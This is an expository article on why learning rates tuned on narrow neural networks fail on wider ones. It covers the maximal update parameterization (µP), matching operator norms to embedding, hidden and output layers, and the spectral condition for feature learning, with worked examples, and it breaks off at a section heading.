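# Operator norms of weight updates and the transfer of hyperparameters across model widths

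## Why a learning rate tuned on a small model can fail on a larger one

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the data. Developers must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers usually find good hyperparameters by training the same network many times with different settings and keeping the best. This is far too expensive for a large model, so they would like to search on a small model and copy the result. Under the customary way of setting up a network, the copied learning rate often fails, because a rate that changes a narrow model's outputs by a moderate amount can change a wider model's outputs by far more.

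### Layers, width and logits

A language model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every item in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Most of the computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on y = Wx, usually after applying some simple nonlinear function to each component. The number of inputs, which is the number of columns of W, is the layer's fan-in; the number of outputs, or rows, is its fan-out. Each output is one row of W multiplied entry by entry with x and added up:

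y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + …

Most of what goes wrong with width comes from the number of terms in that sum.

A model's width, n, is the number of components in the hidden vectors that pass between its layers. Widening a model enlarges its matrices unevenly because the vocabulary stays the same size. The embedding layer, which turns a token into a hidden vector, has one column per vocabulary item, so its matrix grows in only one dimension. Its input is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out one column. Hidden layers map one hidden vector to another, so both dimensions of their matrices grow with n. The output layer turns the last hidden vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. Its matrix has one row per item and also grows in only one dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates and rescales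 the logits into probabilities. Microsoft's research blog post *µTransfer* emphasizes that adding up a fixed number of terms is very different from adding up a number of terms that grows with width.

Researchers describe such growth with Θ notation. For a network of width n, a quantity is Θ(n) if it stays between two fixed positive multiples of n when n is large, and Θ(1) if it stays between two positive constants whatever the width.

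### One training step at two widths

At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error), which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An optimizer turns the gradient into a weight update, scaled by the learning rate η, and adds it to the weight matrix W. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts η times the gradient. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, entry by entry, by the square root of a running average of its square, so each weight moves by roughly η regardless of the size of its gradient. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon, a newer method, splits the averaged gradient matrix into directions and stretch factors using the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, discards the stretch factors Σ, and subtracts η·UVᵀ. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos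 and colleagues, 2025) derives all of these from a single template.

Now take one row of the output matrix and a hidden vector whose entries are all +1 or −1, and suppose that a higher logit would lower the loss. The gradient for each weight in the row is a common factor times the matching entry of x. On its first step Adam keeps only the sign, so it adds η to a weight where x has +1 and subtracts η where x has −1. Every term in the sum then pushes the same way:

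change in logit = η·|x_1| + … + η·|x_n| = η·n

With η = 0.001, each weight moves by 0.001 in models of width 512 and 2048 alike, but the token's logit rises by 0.512 in the smaller model and by 2.048 in the larger one. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so if the other logits stay fixed, the token's odds are multiplied by about 1.7 in the smaller model and about 7.8 in the larger one.

If the signs of the update were random, most terms would cancel and the logit would move by about η·√n, or 0.02 and 0.05. Initial weights are random in this way, which is why the older heuristics for choosing them keep signals steady at the start of training but then stop helping. Microsoft attributes the difference to gradient updates being correlated with the input data, unlike random initial weights. A real training batch mixes many examples and the signs match only in part, so η·n is an upper bound on how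 far Adam's first step can move this logit.

The same sum appears in every row of a hidden layer, so each component of the next hidden vector can also move by up to η·n. Each component of the embedding layer's output moves by only about η, because the layer selects a single column and does not sum over the width.

The problem also occurs with plain SGD. *Tensor Programs V*, which turned these observations into a tuning method, gives a two-matrix example. The network is f(x) = VᵀUx, where U and V are columns of n random numbers, of size about 1 in U and about 1/√n in V. One SGD step adds a multiple of U to V, so the new output contains a multiple of UᵀU, a sum of n squares that grows roughly in proportion to n.

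### Standard parameterization

A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width. Standard parameterization uses random initial weights with variance proportional to 1/fan-in and one learning rate for every layer. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) calls it the dominant practice for large models, with developers retuning the learning rate at each scale. The initialization works because weights of size 1/√n keep a random sum of n terms at Θ(1), but standard parameterization has no comparable rule for the size of the updates. *Dobb* (2026), an optimizer paper, notes that AdamW's update per weight stays the same size as width grows. It therefore extrapolates the learning rates for its models of 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters from the best values measured at smaller sizes, instead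 of assuming that a good value would carry over.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained small image classifiers with SGD at widths from 256 to 8192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, less than the simple calculation would suggest for a 32-fold increase in width. The best value for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, if training did not diverge outright. According to *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), a learning rate tuned for AdamW or Muon at 512 hidden units can make training diverge or slow it markedly at 2048.

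Developers have lowered the learning rate as models grow, as OpenAI did with its 2020 language model GPT-3, but a single rate governs all layers at once. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the full version of the same work, tracked a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) over its first four Adam steps. Under standard parameterization, the changes in the logits and in the attention logits, the scores that set how much each position in the text draws on the others, grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. A rate low enough to control the changes in the output layer of a very wide model therefore leaves its embeddings almost where they started. In that paper's tests, a transformer of width 8192 under standard parameterization did worse than its better-scaled counterpart even at its own best learning rate.

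### Feature learning and the lazy regime

That undertrained embedding layer is one case of a more general problem. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) defines feature learning as training in which the entries of the hidden vectors have size Θ(1) and each step changes them by Θ(1). If the changes shrink towards zero as the width grows, the network enters the lazy, or kernel, regime, where its weights stay close to their random starting values. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) describes a network in this regime as evolving as a linear model. It can still fit data, but only by recombining the features present at its random initialization.

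Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered all the ways of scaling the initialization, the learning rate and a constant multiplier on each layer by powers of the width. They proved that, as width goes to infinity, any such scheme in which training neither diverges nor leaves the network's function unchanged produces either a feature-learning network or a lazy one. Standard parameterization trains stably only with learning rates of order 1/n, where n is the width, and with those it becomes lazy. In their word embeddings trained on text, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the lazy limit but separated into cities and states in the feature-learning limit. The theorem concerns infinite width, and ordinary finite networks under standard parameterization do learn features. But it suggests that they move toward lazy behavior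 as they get wider if the learning rate is lowered to keep training stable, which is a reason not to rely on turning down one global learning rate.

### µP

Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parameterization (µP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without causing a blow-up at large width. They derived it for SGD, and then extended it to Adam with colleagues. The Adam version is shown here next to standard parameterization, with η as the one learning rate the developer tunes.

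| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | η | η |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | η | η/fan-in |
| Output | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² | η | η/fan-in |

The embedding layer's fan-in is the vocabulary size, so nothing in its row depends on width. The fan-in of hidden and output layers grows with the width n. Transformers need one further change, which is to divide the attention logits, each a dot product of two vectors of dimension d, by d instead of the usual √d.

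In practice, developers pick a base width at which µP and standard parameterization coincide, then divide the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by the ratio of the new width to the base width. With a base width of 512 and η = 0.001, a model of width 2048 trains its hidden and output layers at 0.00025 and its embeddings at 0.001. The logit in the calculation above then moves by 0.00025 × 2048 = 0.512, the same as in the narrow model. Operator norms, which measure the most that a matrix can enlarge a vector, provide a justification for the whole table.

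### Tuning small and training large

Hyperparameter transfer occurs when the best settings for a small model, the proxy, remain the best or nearly the best for a larger one, the target. Researchers set up both models in µP, search for the best settings on the proxy, copy them to the target and train it once. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) frames the choice as how to use a fixed computing budget, either on a search at a single width or on a search at a smaller width followed by one large run. Transfer is useful only if the proxy is wide enough that its best settings have stopped changing with width, yet narrow enough that its loss is still clearly worse than the target's, since otherwise the target would be unnecessary. The 2022 paper calls this combination a theoretical puzzle.

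The test that made µP widely known comes from that 2022 paper, a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI. The target was a version of GPT-3 with width 4096 and 6.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the current models of 405 and 671 billion that Pethick and colleagues mention. The proxy had width 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target. The team did 467 runs on the proxy in a random search over the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and four multipliers inside the model. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens of text and 117 used 16 billion, compared with 300 billion for the target, and about a fifth of them diverged. The search used about 7% as much compute as training the target. The same 467 runs at full width would have used roughly eleven times as much compute as training the target.

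The model trained with the transferred settings reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new baseline of the same size trained with GPT-3's original settings. On most evaluation tasks, it came close to the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the team discovered after the experiments that the baseline had mistakenly used absolute attention instead of relative attention, which the µP model used. The µP model also diverged repeatedly in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit but kept the baseline in 16-bit. Some of the gain may therefore come from attention or precision. Because the team did not sweep the learning rate on the target model, the experiment shows that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best.

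A smaller translation experiment in the same paper gives cleaner evidence. The target model had 40 million parameters, and the proxy was a quarter as wide. The same amount of computation allowed a search to try either 5 settings on the target or 64 on the proxy, and each search was repeated 25 times. The median BLEU, a translation quality score where higher is better, was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, with 35.27 against 33.62. When settings were copied from a proxy under standard parameterization, training diverged.

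More recent work has found the same pattern in newer architectures. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) reports that the best AdamW learning rate stays the same across four widths under µP but shifts substantially under standard parameterization. The reason µP works so well is less settled. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, object that µP's rules rest on strong assumptions about how a layer's inputs align with its weights and updates. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a general proof of learning-rate transfer as an open question.

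## Measuring an update: a norm for each type of layer

The size of individual weight changes is a poor guide to how an update affects a layer's output, because a wider layer sums more terms. A better measure has to account for the vectors the layer receives and how the network uses its output, both of which differ between the embedding, hidden and output layers.

### Why entry size and the Frobenius norm mislead

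The simplest measures treat a matrix as a list of numbers. Two examples are the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two matrices can have the same value for both measures and still act very differently on a vector.

Let R be a 1024 × 1024 matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 1/32. Let S be a matrix of the same shape with entries S_ij = u_i·v_j/32, where each u_i and v_j is +1 or −1. The rows of S are identical up to sign, so S has rank one. Both matrices have an RMS entry of 1/32 and a Frobenius norm of 32.

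When S multiplies v, each output is a sum of 1024 terms of size 1/32 with the same sign, which gives +32 or −32, so S enlarges v by a factor of 32. R enlarges no vector nearly as much. By a standard result of random matrix theory, which Yang and colleagues use, its largest enlargement factor is about the standard deviation of its entries times (√fan-in + √fan-out), which here is 2. A matrix's largest enlargement factor, with input and output both measured by Euclidean length, is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value.

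| 1024 × 1024 matrix | RMS entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/32 | 32 | about 2 |
| Rank one, same entry size | 1/32 | 32 | 32 |
| Rank one, smaller entries | 1/512 | 2 | 2 |

This gap grows with width. At width 4096, a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1/64 still has a spectral norm of about 2, while a rank-one matrix with entries of that size has a spectral norm of 64.

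Initial weights look like R, and gradient updates look much more like S. For a single training example, the SGD update is a column of error signals times the layer's input as a row, a rank-one matrix, and a batch update sums many of these. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of such updates, the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, which roughly counts how many directions matter. In a small image classifier with hidden layers of width 300, it stayed below 10 even for large batches, out of a possible 300.

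This undermines a popular rule for choosing step sizes, which makes the Frobenius norm of each update a fixed fraction of the Frobenius norm of the weights. Suppose the fraction is 1%. At width 1024 the weights have a Frobenius norm of 32, so a rank-one update has a Frobenius norm of 0.32, and its spectral norm is the same. At width 4096 both norms of the update are 0.64. The spectral norm of the weights is about 2 at either width, so the update is twice as large relative to the weights in the wider layer. Yang and colleagues trace the error to an assumption that weights and updates have the same structure, and they correct the rule by dividing by the square root of the smaller of fan-in and fan-out.

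The same arithmetic explains why the weights of wide networks seem to barely change during training. In the table, the rank-one matrix with spectral norm 2 has entries 16 times smaller than those of the random matrix. An update can therefore affect the layer's output as much as the weights do, even though its individual entries look negligible next to theirs.

The Frobenius norm is still a useful, easily computed substitute for the spectral norm when the update's stable rank is known to be low. Whether the stable rank is low depends on the optimizer. Muon's update UVᵀ stretches every direction equally, so an n × n update with spectral norm 1 has a Frobenius norm of √n.

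### Three norms and their formulas

An operator norm generalizes the spectral norm by allowing a different measure of size on each side of the matrix. Given a norm α for inputs and a norm β for outputs, it is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size:

‖A‖_α→β = max ‖Ax‖_β / ‖x‖_α, over all x ≠ 0

It follows that ‖Ax‖_β is at most ‖A‖_α→β times ‖x‖_α for every input x. Multiplying a matrix by η multiplies its norm by η, so the norm of a weight update includes the learning rate.

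Three vector norms are enough to measure updates to the layers of a language model. The 1-norm ‖x‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The infinity norm ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value. The RMS norm is the Euclidean length ‖x‖_2 divided by √n, where n is the number of entries. A vector of ones therefore has an RMS norm of 1 at any width, although its Euclidean length grows as √n.

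The 1-to-RMS norm is the largest RMS of any column. The product Ax is a weighted sum of the columns of A, with the entries of x as weights. A norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms, so

‖Ax‖_RMS ≤ |x_1|·‖col_1‖_RMS + |x_2|·‖col_2‖_RMS + …

‖Ax‖_RMS ≤ (largest column RMS) · ‖x‖_1

A one-hot vector that picks out the largest column turns both inequalities into equalities, so no smaller bound will do.

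For the RMS-to-RMS norm, write both sides in terms of Euclidean length:

‖Ax‖_RMS / ‖x‖_RMS = (‖Ax‖_2 / √fan-out) / (‖x‖_2 / √fan-in)

‖Ax‖_RMS / ‖x‖_RMS = √(fan-in/fan-out) · ‖Ax‖_2 / ‖x‖_2

The largest value of the last ratio is the spectral norm, so the RMS-to-RMS norm is √(fan-in/fan-out) times the spectral norm. For matrices between hidden vectors of equal width, the factor is 1, so the two norms are equal.

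The RMS-to-infinity norm starts from a single output, y_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the Euclidean length of row i times the Euclidean length of x:

|y_i| ≤ ‖row_i‖_2 · ‖x‖_2

|y_i| ≤ (√fan-in · ‖row_i‖_RMS) · (√fan-in · ‖x‖_RMS)

|y_i| ≤ fan-in · ‖row_i‖_RMS · ‖x‖_RMS

Equality holds when x is a multiple of the row. The largest output therefore comes from the longest row, and the RMS-to-infinity norm is fan-in times the largest row RMS. Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it this way in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*. Other papers use the equivalent form, √fan-in times the largest Euclidean row length.

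Adam's first update to a row of the output matrix has entries that are all +η or −η, so the formula gives η·n, the same limit on the change in a logit as before.

### A worked example

Take a matrix A with fan-out 2 and fan-in 4, whose rows are (4, 2, 2, 1) and (0, 1, −1, 0).

Its columns are (4, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 0). The first has the largest RMS, √(16/2) ≈ 2.83, which is the 1-to-RMS norm.

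The two rows are perpendicular, because 4·0 + 2·1 + 2·(−1) + 1·0 = 0, so the singular values are the lengths of the rows, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5 and √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. The spectral norm is the larger of these, 5, and the RMS-to-RMS norm is √(4/2) · 5 ≈ 7.07.

The first row has an RMS of √(25/4) = 2.5 and the second has an RMS of about 0.71, so the RMS-to-infinity norm is 4 · 2.5 = 10.

We can check this with the first row rescaled to RMS 1, which is x = (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4). The first output is 6.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 10 and the second is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The largest output is 10, and the RMS of (10, 0) is 7.07, so this input reaches both maxima. The Frobenius norm of A is √27 ≈ 5.20, which matches none of the three.

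### Matching the norm to the layer

*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) gives a principle for choosing between these norms. The input norm should describe the vectors a layer receives. The output norm should describe how large the layer's outputs ought to be and what kind of change in them matters. Two matrices of the same shape can therefore need different norms.

An embedding layer receives one-hot vectors, whose 1-norm is always 1, and should produce hidden vectors with entries of typical size 1. The 1-to-RMS norm fits both requirements, and for an update it equals the largest RMS change to any token's vector. The RMS norm would be a bad choice for the input because it also covers dense inputs, which the layer never receives. With the vocabulary of 128,256 items that Filatov and colleagues use, a one-hot vector has an RMS of 1/√128,256, or about 0.0028. If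 the embedding matrix had an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1, every token vector would therefore have an RMS of at most about 0.0028.

The appropriate norm depends on the layer's input, not its position in the network. For example, an image model's first layer usually receives pixel values rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This input is dense, so the RMS-to-RMS norm is appropriate.

Hidden layers map dense vectors to dense vectors. Using the RMS norm for both input and output controls the size of a typical entry, and many architectures help by rescaling vectors between layers. In the models of Filatov and colleagues, a normalization step gives the input of every matrix multiplication an RMS of exactly 1, so the RMS-to-RMS norm of an update is the largest RMS change it can make to the layer's output. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* that actual changes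 come close to this limit because gradient updates are sums of matrices that align with the layer's inputs.

Even here, RMS is one option among several. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025) list three ways to stop hidden vectors from growing too large: bounding the average absolute entry, the RMS or the largest entry. An RMS bound allows outliers, since a vector of width n with RMS 1 can have one entry as large as √n. Large and colleagues suggest an infinity-to-infinity norm as an alternative that takes less compute, because it equals the largest sum of absolute values along a row and needs no singular values.

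### Why the output layer needs its own norm

The output layer also receives a dense hidden vector, so the RMS norm suits its input. But its outputs are logits, and each one matters separately. If an update raises one logit by 5 and leaves the other 128,255 unchanged, the odds of that token rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148. The RMS norm of this change is only 5/358, or about 0.014, while its infinity norm is 5.

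A bound on the infinity norm of the change in the logits also bounds the change in the loss. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. If no logit changes by more than c, neither term changes by more than c, so no log-probability changes by more than 2c. The same limit applies to the training loss on a token, which is minus the log-probability of the correct answer. An RMS change of c gives a far weaker guarantee, since one logit could have changed by 358c. The infinity norm can also overstate a change, because adding the same amount to every logit gives an infinity norm equal to that amount but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

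The two candidate norms for the output layer always stand in a fixed order. For any vector y with m entries, the RMS is at most the largest entry, and the largest entry is at most √m times the RMS. Applying this to y = Ax for every input x gives

‖A‖_RMS→RMS ≤ ‖A‖_RMS→∞ ≤ √fan-out · ‖A‖_RMS→RMS

In the worked example, the fan-out is 2 and the ratio 10/7.07 is √2, the largest possible for that fan-out. The ratio reaches this limit because the input that produces the largest output leaves the other output at zero. With 128,256 logits, the limit is about 358.

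Actual updates can fall at either end of this range. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the correct token. Early in training, when the predictions are nearly uniform, this vector is close to −1 at the correct token and close to zero everywhere else. An SGD update from one example therefore changes almost only the correct token's row of the output matrix, and its RMS-to-infinity norm is nearly 358 times its RMS-to-RMS norm. In Adam's first update on the same example, all the rows have the same length, so every logit can move equally far and both norms are η·n.

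The limit of √fan-out depends on the vocabulary size, not the width. For a fixed vocabulary, both norms therefore give the same rule for scaling updates with width, which is why Yang and colleagues could use one spectral formula for every layer. The choice of norm still affects the step size that a given learning rate produces, and it determines how an optimizer built on the norm divides that step among the tokens.

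### Norms that fit together from layer to layer

A norm for one layer is of limited use unless it also helps to control a stack of layers. Ruihan Xu, Jiajin Li and Yiping Lu state the requirement in *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*. Suppose every hidden layer uses the same pair of norms, "in" for its input and "out" for its output. An operator norm bounds the output of one layer in the "out" norm, but the bound for the next layer needs its input in the "in" norm. The two bounds multiply cleanly only if

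‖x‖_in ≤ ‖x‖_out for every vector x

If this compatibility condition fails, each boundary between layers adds a factor equal to the largest possible ratio of the "in" norm to the "out" norm.

The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p. The 1-norm, the Euclidean length and the infinity norm are the cases p = 1, 2 and ∞, and for a vector of n ones they equal n, √n and 1. A smaller p gives a larger norm, so a p-to-q operator norm with p smaller than q violates the condition. The extra factor can reach n^(1/p − 1/q) at each boundary.

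This goes wrong, for example, with the 2-to-infinity norm, which is the Euclidean length of the longest row. An n × n matrix with every entry equal to 1/√n has rows of length 1, so its norm is 1. If the input vector also has every entry equal to 1/√n, its length is 1 and each output is n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1, the largest value the norm allows. But the output vector has Euclidean length √n, so a second copy of the matrix produces outputs of √n and a third produces outputs of n. Each output after three layers of norm 1 is therefore 512 at width 512 and 2048 at width 2048.

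The remedy in the paper is to replace the sum inside each p-norm with an average:

‖x‖_(p, mean) = ((|x_1|^p + … + |x_n|^p) / n)^(1/p)

For p = 1 this is the mean absolute value, for p = 2 it is the RMS norm, and as p goes to infinity it is still the largest entry. A vector of ones now has norm 1 for every p and every n. By the generalized mean inequality, these averages never decrease as p grows, so the order of the norms reverses and the condition holds whenever p is at most q. In the example, the RMS-to-infinity norm of the matrix is n · (1/√n) = √n. Dividing the matrix by √n brings this norm to 1 and the entries to 1/n, so a vector of ones passes through any number of layers unchanged at any width.

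The spectral norm uses the Euclidean length on both sides, so it satisfies the condition and chains well between hidden layers, but it causes problems at the ends of the network. A token vector with entries near 1 has Euclidean length √n, and an embedding whose column lengths stay at 1 has entries that shrink as 1/√n. The RMS norm avoids these factors of √n. In the sequence 1-to-RMS, RMS-to-RMS, RMS-to-infinity, each layer's output norm is also the next layer's input norm. The paper's bound on how fast the loss can change uses these norms in the case p = q = 2.

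### Where the assignments came from

Yang and colleagues introduced the RMS-to-RMS view of single layers in 2023. The following year, Large and colleagues combined the layers' norms into a single norm for a whole network, the modular norm. They treat each layer as a module with a norm for its weights, a sensitivity that bounds how much its output can change per unit change in its input, and a mass that sets its share of the learning. A module is "well-normed" if its sensitivity bound holds and a weight update of norm c changes its output by at most c, to first order. A linear layer is well-normed if its inputs have an RMS of at most 1 and its weights have an RMS-to-RMS norm of at most 1. Large and colleagues used orthogonal initial weights to meet these conditions at the start of training, but did not enforce them afterward.

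For two layers in sequence with masses m₁ and m₂, total mass M, and sensitivity s₂ for the second layer, the norm of a joint update is

max( s₂ · (M/m₁) · ‖ΔW₁‖, (M/m₂) · ‖ΔW₂‖ )

‖ΔW₁‖ and ‖ΔW₂‖ are the operator norms of the two layers' updates. The factor s₂ appears because a change in the first layer's output passes through the second. With equal masses and s₂ = 1, each layer's update can have norm at most ½ when the joint update has norm 1, so each layer contributes at most half of the maximum change in the final output. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the norm for larger networks.

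Taking the maximum of the layers' norms, rather than their sum, lets every layer change at each step. Bernstein and Newhouse compare it with a 2017 method by Thomas Flynn that uses a weighted sum. A sum puts one limit on all the layers together, so steepest descent changes only the layer that reduces the loss most per unit of weighted norm. With a maximum, steepest descent updates each layer up to its own limit. Bernstein and Newhouse also moved from rescaling an update to deriving its direction from the norm, through what they call a duality map.

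Both papers define modules for embedding, linear and convolutional layers, but neither gives the output layer its own norm. Filatov and colleagues credit Pethick and colleagues with adding the RMS-to-infinity norm to the set. Filatov and colleagues use it for their output layers, reasoning that these layers map a continuous hidden vector onto a discrete vocabulary.

Pethick and colleagues themselves recommend something different for the last layer. Their paper lists RMS-to-RMS, RMS-to-infinity and 1-to-infinity as options, and favors 1-to-infinity, which is simply the largest absolute entry of the matrix. No row can have an RMS above its largest entry, so

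‖A‖_RMS→∞ ≤ fan-in · ‖A‖_1→∞

The printed version of this bound has 1/fan-in where fan-in belongs, but the resulting update rule is correct. Before scaling by the learning rate, the rule sets every entry of the update to +1/fan-in or −1/fan-in, so each row has an RMS of 1/fan-in and the matrix has an RMS-to-infinity norm of exactly 1. The two choices therefore give output-layer updates of the same size but different directions.

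They prefer the largest entry mainly because of weight sharing, in which a model uses one matrix as its embedding and, transposed, as its output layer. Transposing swaps rows and columns, so a norm based on either would have to change with the matrix's role, while the largest entry stays the same. Their language-model experiments used the largest-entry norm for both the embedding and output layers, so the good results they report for their optimizer, Scion, do not test the RMS-to-infinity norm.

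The embedding norm is also open to dispute. In a footnote to *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) report, without giving numbers, that normalizing the columns of the embedding update, as the 1-to-RMS norm prescribes, hurt performance, and they used sign updates instead. A matrix of +1s and −1s has a column RMS of 1, so both updates let a token's vector move equally far. Their objection is therefore to the direction of the update, not its scaling with width.

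## Why fixing the update norm should keep the best learning rate fixed

With a suitable norm for each layer, a developer can make weight updates equally large at every width, but this alone does not determine which learning rate is best. At a given width, the curve of final loss against learning rate is usually U-shaped, because small rates train too slowly and large ones make training unstable. The best learning rate transfers only if these curves reach their lowest points at the same learning rate for every width.

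Some arguments that the best learning rate will stay the same across widths depend on every layer continuing to learn at the same pace as the network widens. Others bound how steep and curved the loss can be. For one simplified kind of network, the best learning rate can be calculated directly.

### The spectral condition

Feature learning keeps hidden vectors and their changes at Θ(1). Yang and colleagues turn this into a spectral condition on the matrices. For a layer with dense inputs, weights W and weight update ΔW,

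‖W‖_RMS→RMS = Θ(1) and ‖ΔW‖_RMS→RMS = Θ(1)

Equivalently, both spectral norms must scale as √(fan-out/fan-in).

The proof begins with a simple case, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, trained for one gradient step on one example. Layer ℓ computes h_ℓ = W_ℓ·h_(ℓ−1), where h_0 is the input. The proof goes through the layers in order, showing that if h_(ℓ−1) and its change from the gradient step have the right size, so do h_ℓ and its change.

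After the step, both the layer's weights and its input have changed. Subtracting the old output from the new one leaves three terms:

Δh_ℓ = ΔW_ℓ·h_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ·Δh_(ℓ−1) + ΔW_ℓ·Δh_(ℓ−1)

With RMS norms throughout, this gives

‖Δh_ℓ‖ ≤ ‖ΔW_ℓ‖·‖h_(ℓ−1)‖ + ‖W_ℓ‖·‖Δh_(ℓ−1)‖ + ‖ΔW_ℓ‖·‖Δh_(ℓ−1)‖

Under the spectral condition, every factor on the right is at most a constant. If the weights have norm 1, the updates have norm 0.1 and the input has RMS 1, the first layer's output changes by at most 0.1, the second layer's by at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21, and the third layer's by at most 0.331. These bounds don't depend on width. They grow with depth, reaching 1.1^ℓ − 1 after ℓ layers, but the Θ notation in this argument treats depth as a constant.

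### Why the changes do not shrink

The upper bound would hold even if the hidden vectors never moved, so the other half of the proof shows that they move by about as much as the bound allows.

For a single example, the gradient step is the rank-one matrix

ΔW = −η·g·hᵀ

where h is the layer's input and g is the column of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Its spectral norm is η·‖g‖₂·‖h‖₂. Multiplying the matrix by h gives −η·g·‖h‖₂², a vector of length η·‖g‖₂·‖h‖₂². The update therefore enlarges h by exactly its spectral norm, the most it can enlarge any vector. The equality holds for a matrix of any shape, but only for the input that produced the gradient. The update's effect on another input depends on how much that input overlaps with h.

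The initial weights must also pass vectors on without shrinking them too much. A random semi-orthogonal matrix, whose nonzero singular values are all 1, preserves the length of every input if its fan-out is at least its fan-in. An n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ multiplies the length of a given vector by about σ√n, which is half of its spectral norm of about 2σ√n. The argument fails for a matrix with far fewer rows than columns. For example, a single random row of length n typically produces an output only about 1/√n as large as the largest it could produce from an input of the same length. This can affect the output layer of a wide classifier, but the definition of feature learning covers only the hidden vectors below that layer.

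The three terms in Δh_ℓ could in principle nearly cancel, but Yang and colleagues assume that they do not. In the linear case with one example, this assumption is safe for small steps. The derivatives at the layer below are W_ℓᵀ·g, so that layer's update moves its output along −W_ℓᵀ·g, and layer ℓ turns this into a change along −W_ℓ·W_ℓᵀ·g. The inner product of that vector with −g is ‖W_ℓᵀ·g‖₂², which is never negative. The same holds for every lower layer, so their contributions never oppose layer ℓ's own change along −g. Only terms of higher order in η could cancel it.

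### From the linear case to µP

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to several training steps by assuming that an update does not cancel the weights it is added to, so that the weights keep a norm of Θ(1). They point out that a little randomness in the learning rate would break any exact cancellation. They extend the argument to nonlinear functions by assuming that the function roughly preserves a vector's size. ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, reduces the RMS by a factor of about √2 in their tests. It would violate the assumption only if nearly all its inputs were negative.

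The argument is harder to extend to batches, because the update from a batch of B examples is the average of B one-example updates, and only one of these is sure to align with any particular input. The extension assumes that the others do not cancel it and that B does not grow with width. These assumptions are enough for the Θ scaling, but they guarantee only about 1/B of the one-example effect, which is very little for a batch of many thousands of tokens. For large batches, the argument works in practice only if different examples push the weights in similar directions, as they did in the small image classifiers that Yang and colleagues measured.

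A separate theorem connects the spectral condition to µP within the family of width-scaling rules that Yang and Hu classified. A rule is stable if activations and outputs do not blow up as the width grows. µP is the only stable rule under which, for almost every learning rate, the spectral condition holds after any fixed number of steps once the network is wide enough. The exceptions are isolated learning rates at which an update exactly cancels a weight vector.

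The proof divides each update by its Frobenius norm. As the width n grows, the normalized update approaches a fixed limiting operator, so the ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm stays bounded. For random initial weights, this ratio grows as √n. Under µP, the updates to hidden matrices have Frobenius norm Θ(1), so their spectral norm is also Θ(1). Any other stable rule multiplies the weights or the updates by a power of the width somewhere, which breaks the condition.

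The theorem covers optimizers that process each gradient entry separately, such as SGD and Adam. Muon processes the gradient matrix as a whole and produces an update that stretches every direction equally, so the proof does not apply to it. A developer can still impose the spectral condition on Muon directly, because the norm of its update is known in advance.

The theory also concerns training runs that are short relative to the width. Yang and colleagues tested it well beyond that limit by training three-layer networks of width 16 to 4096 for 10,000 steps on 200 images of airplanes and automobiles. The relative change in the second layer's hidden vectors stayed roughly constant across widths under µP. Under the neural tangent parameterization, a scaling rule that leads to the lazy regime, this change fell as 1/√n. They had not expected such close agreement with the theory.

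### Why the spectral condition does not choose a learning rate

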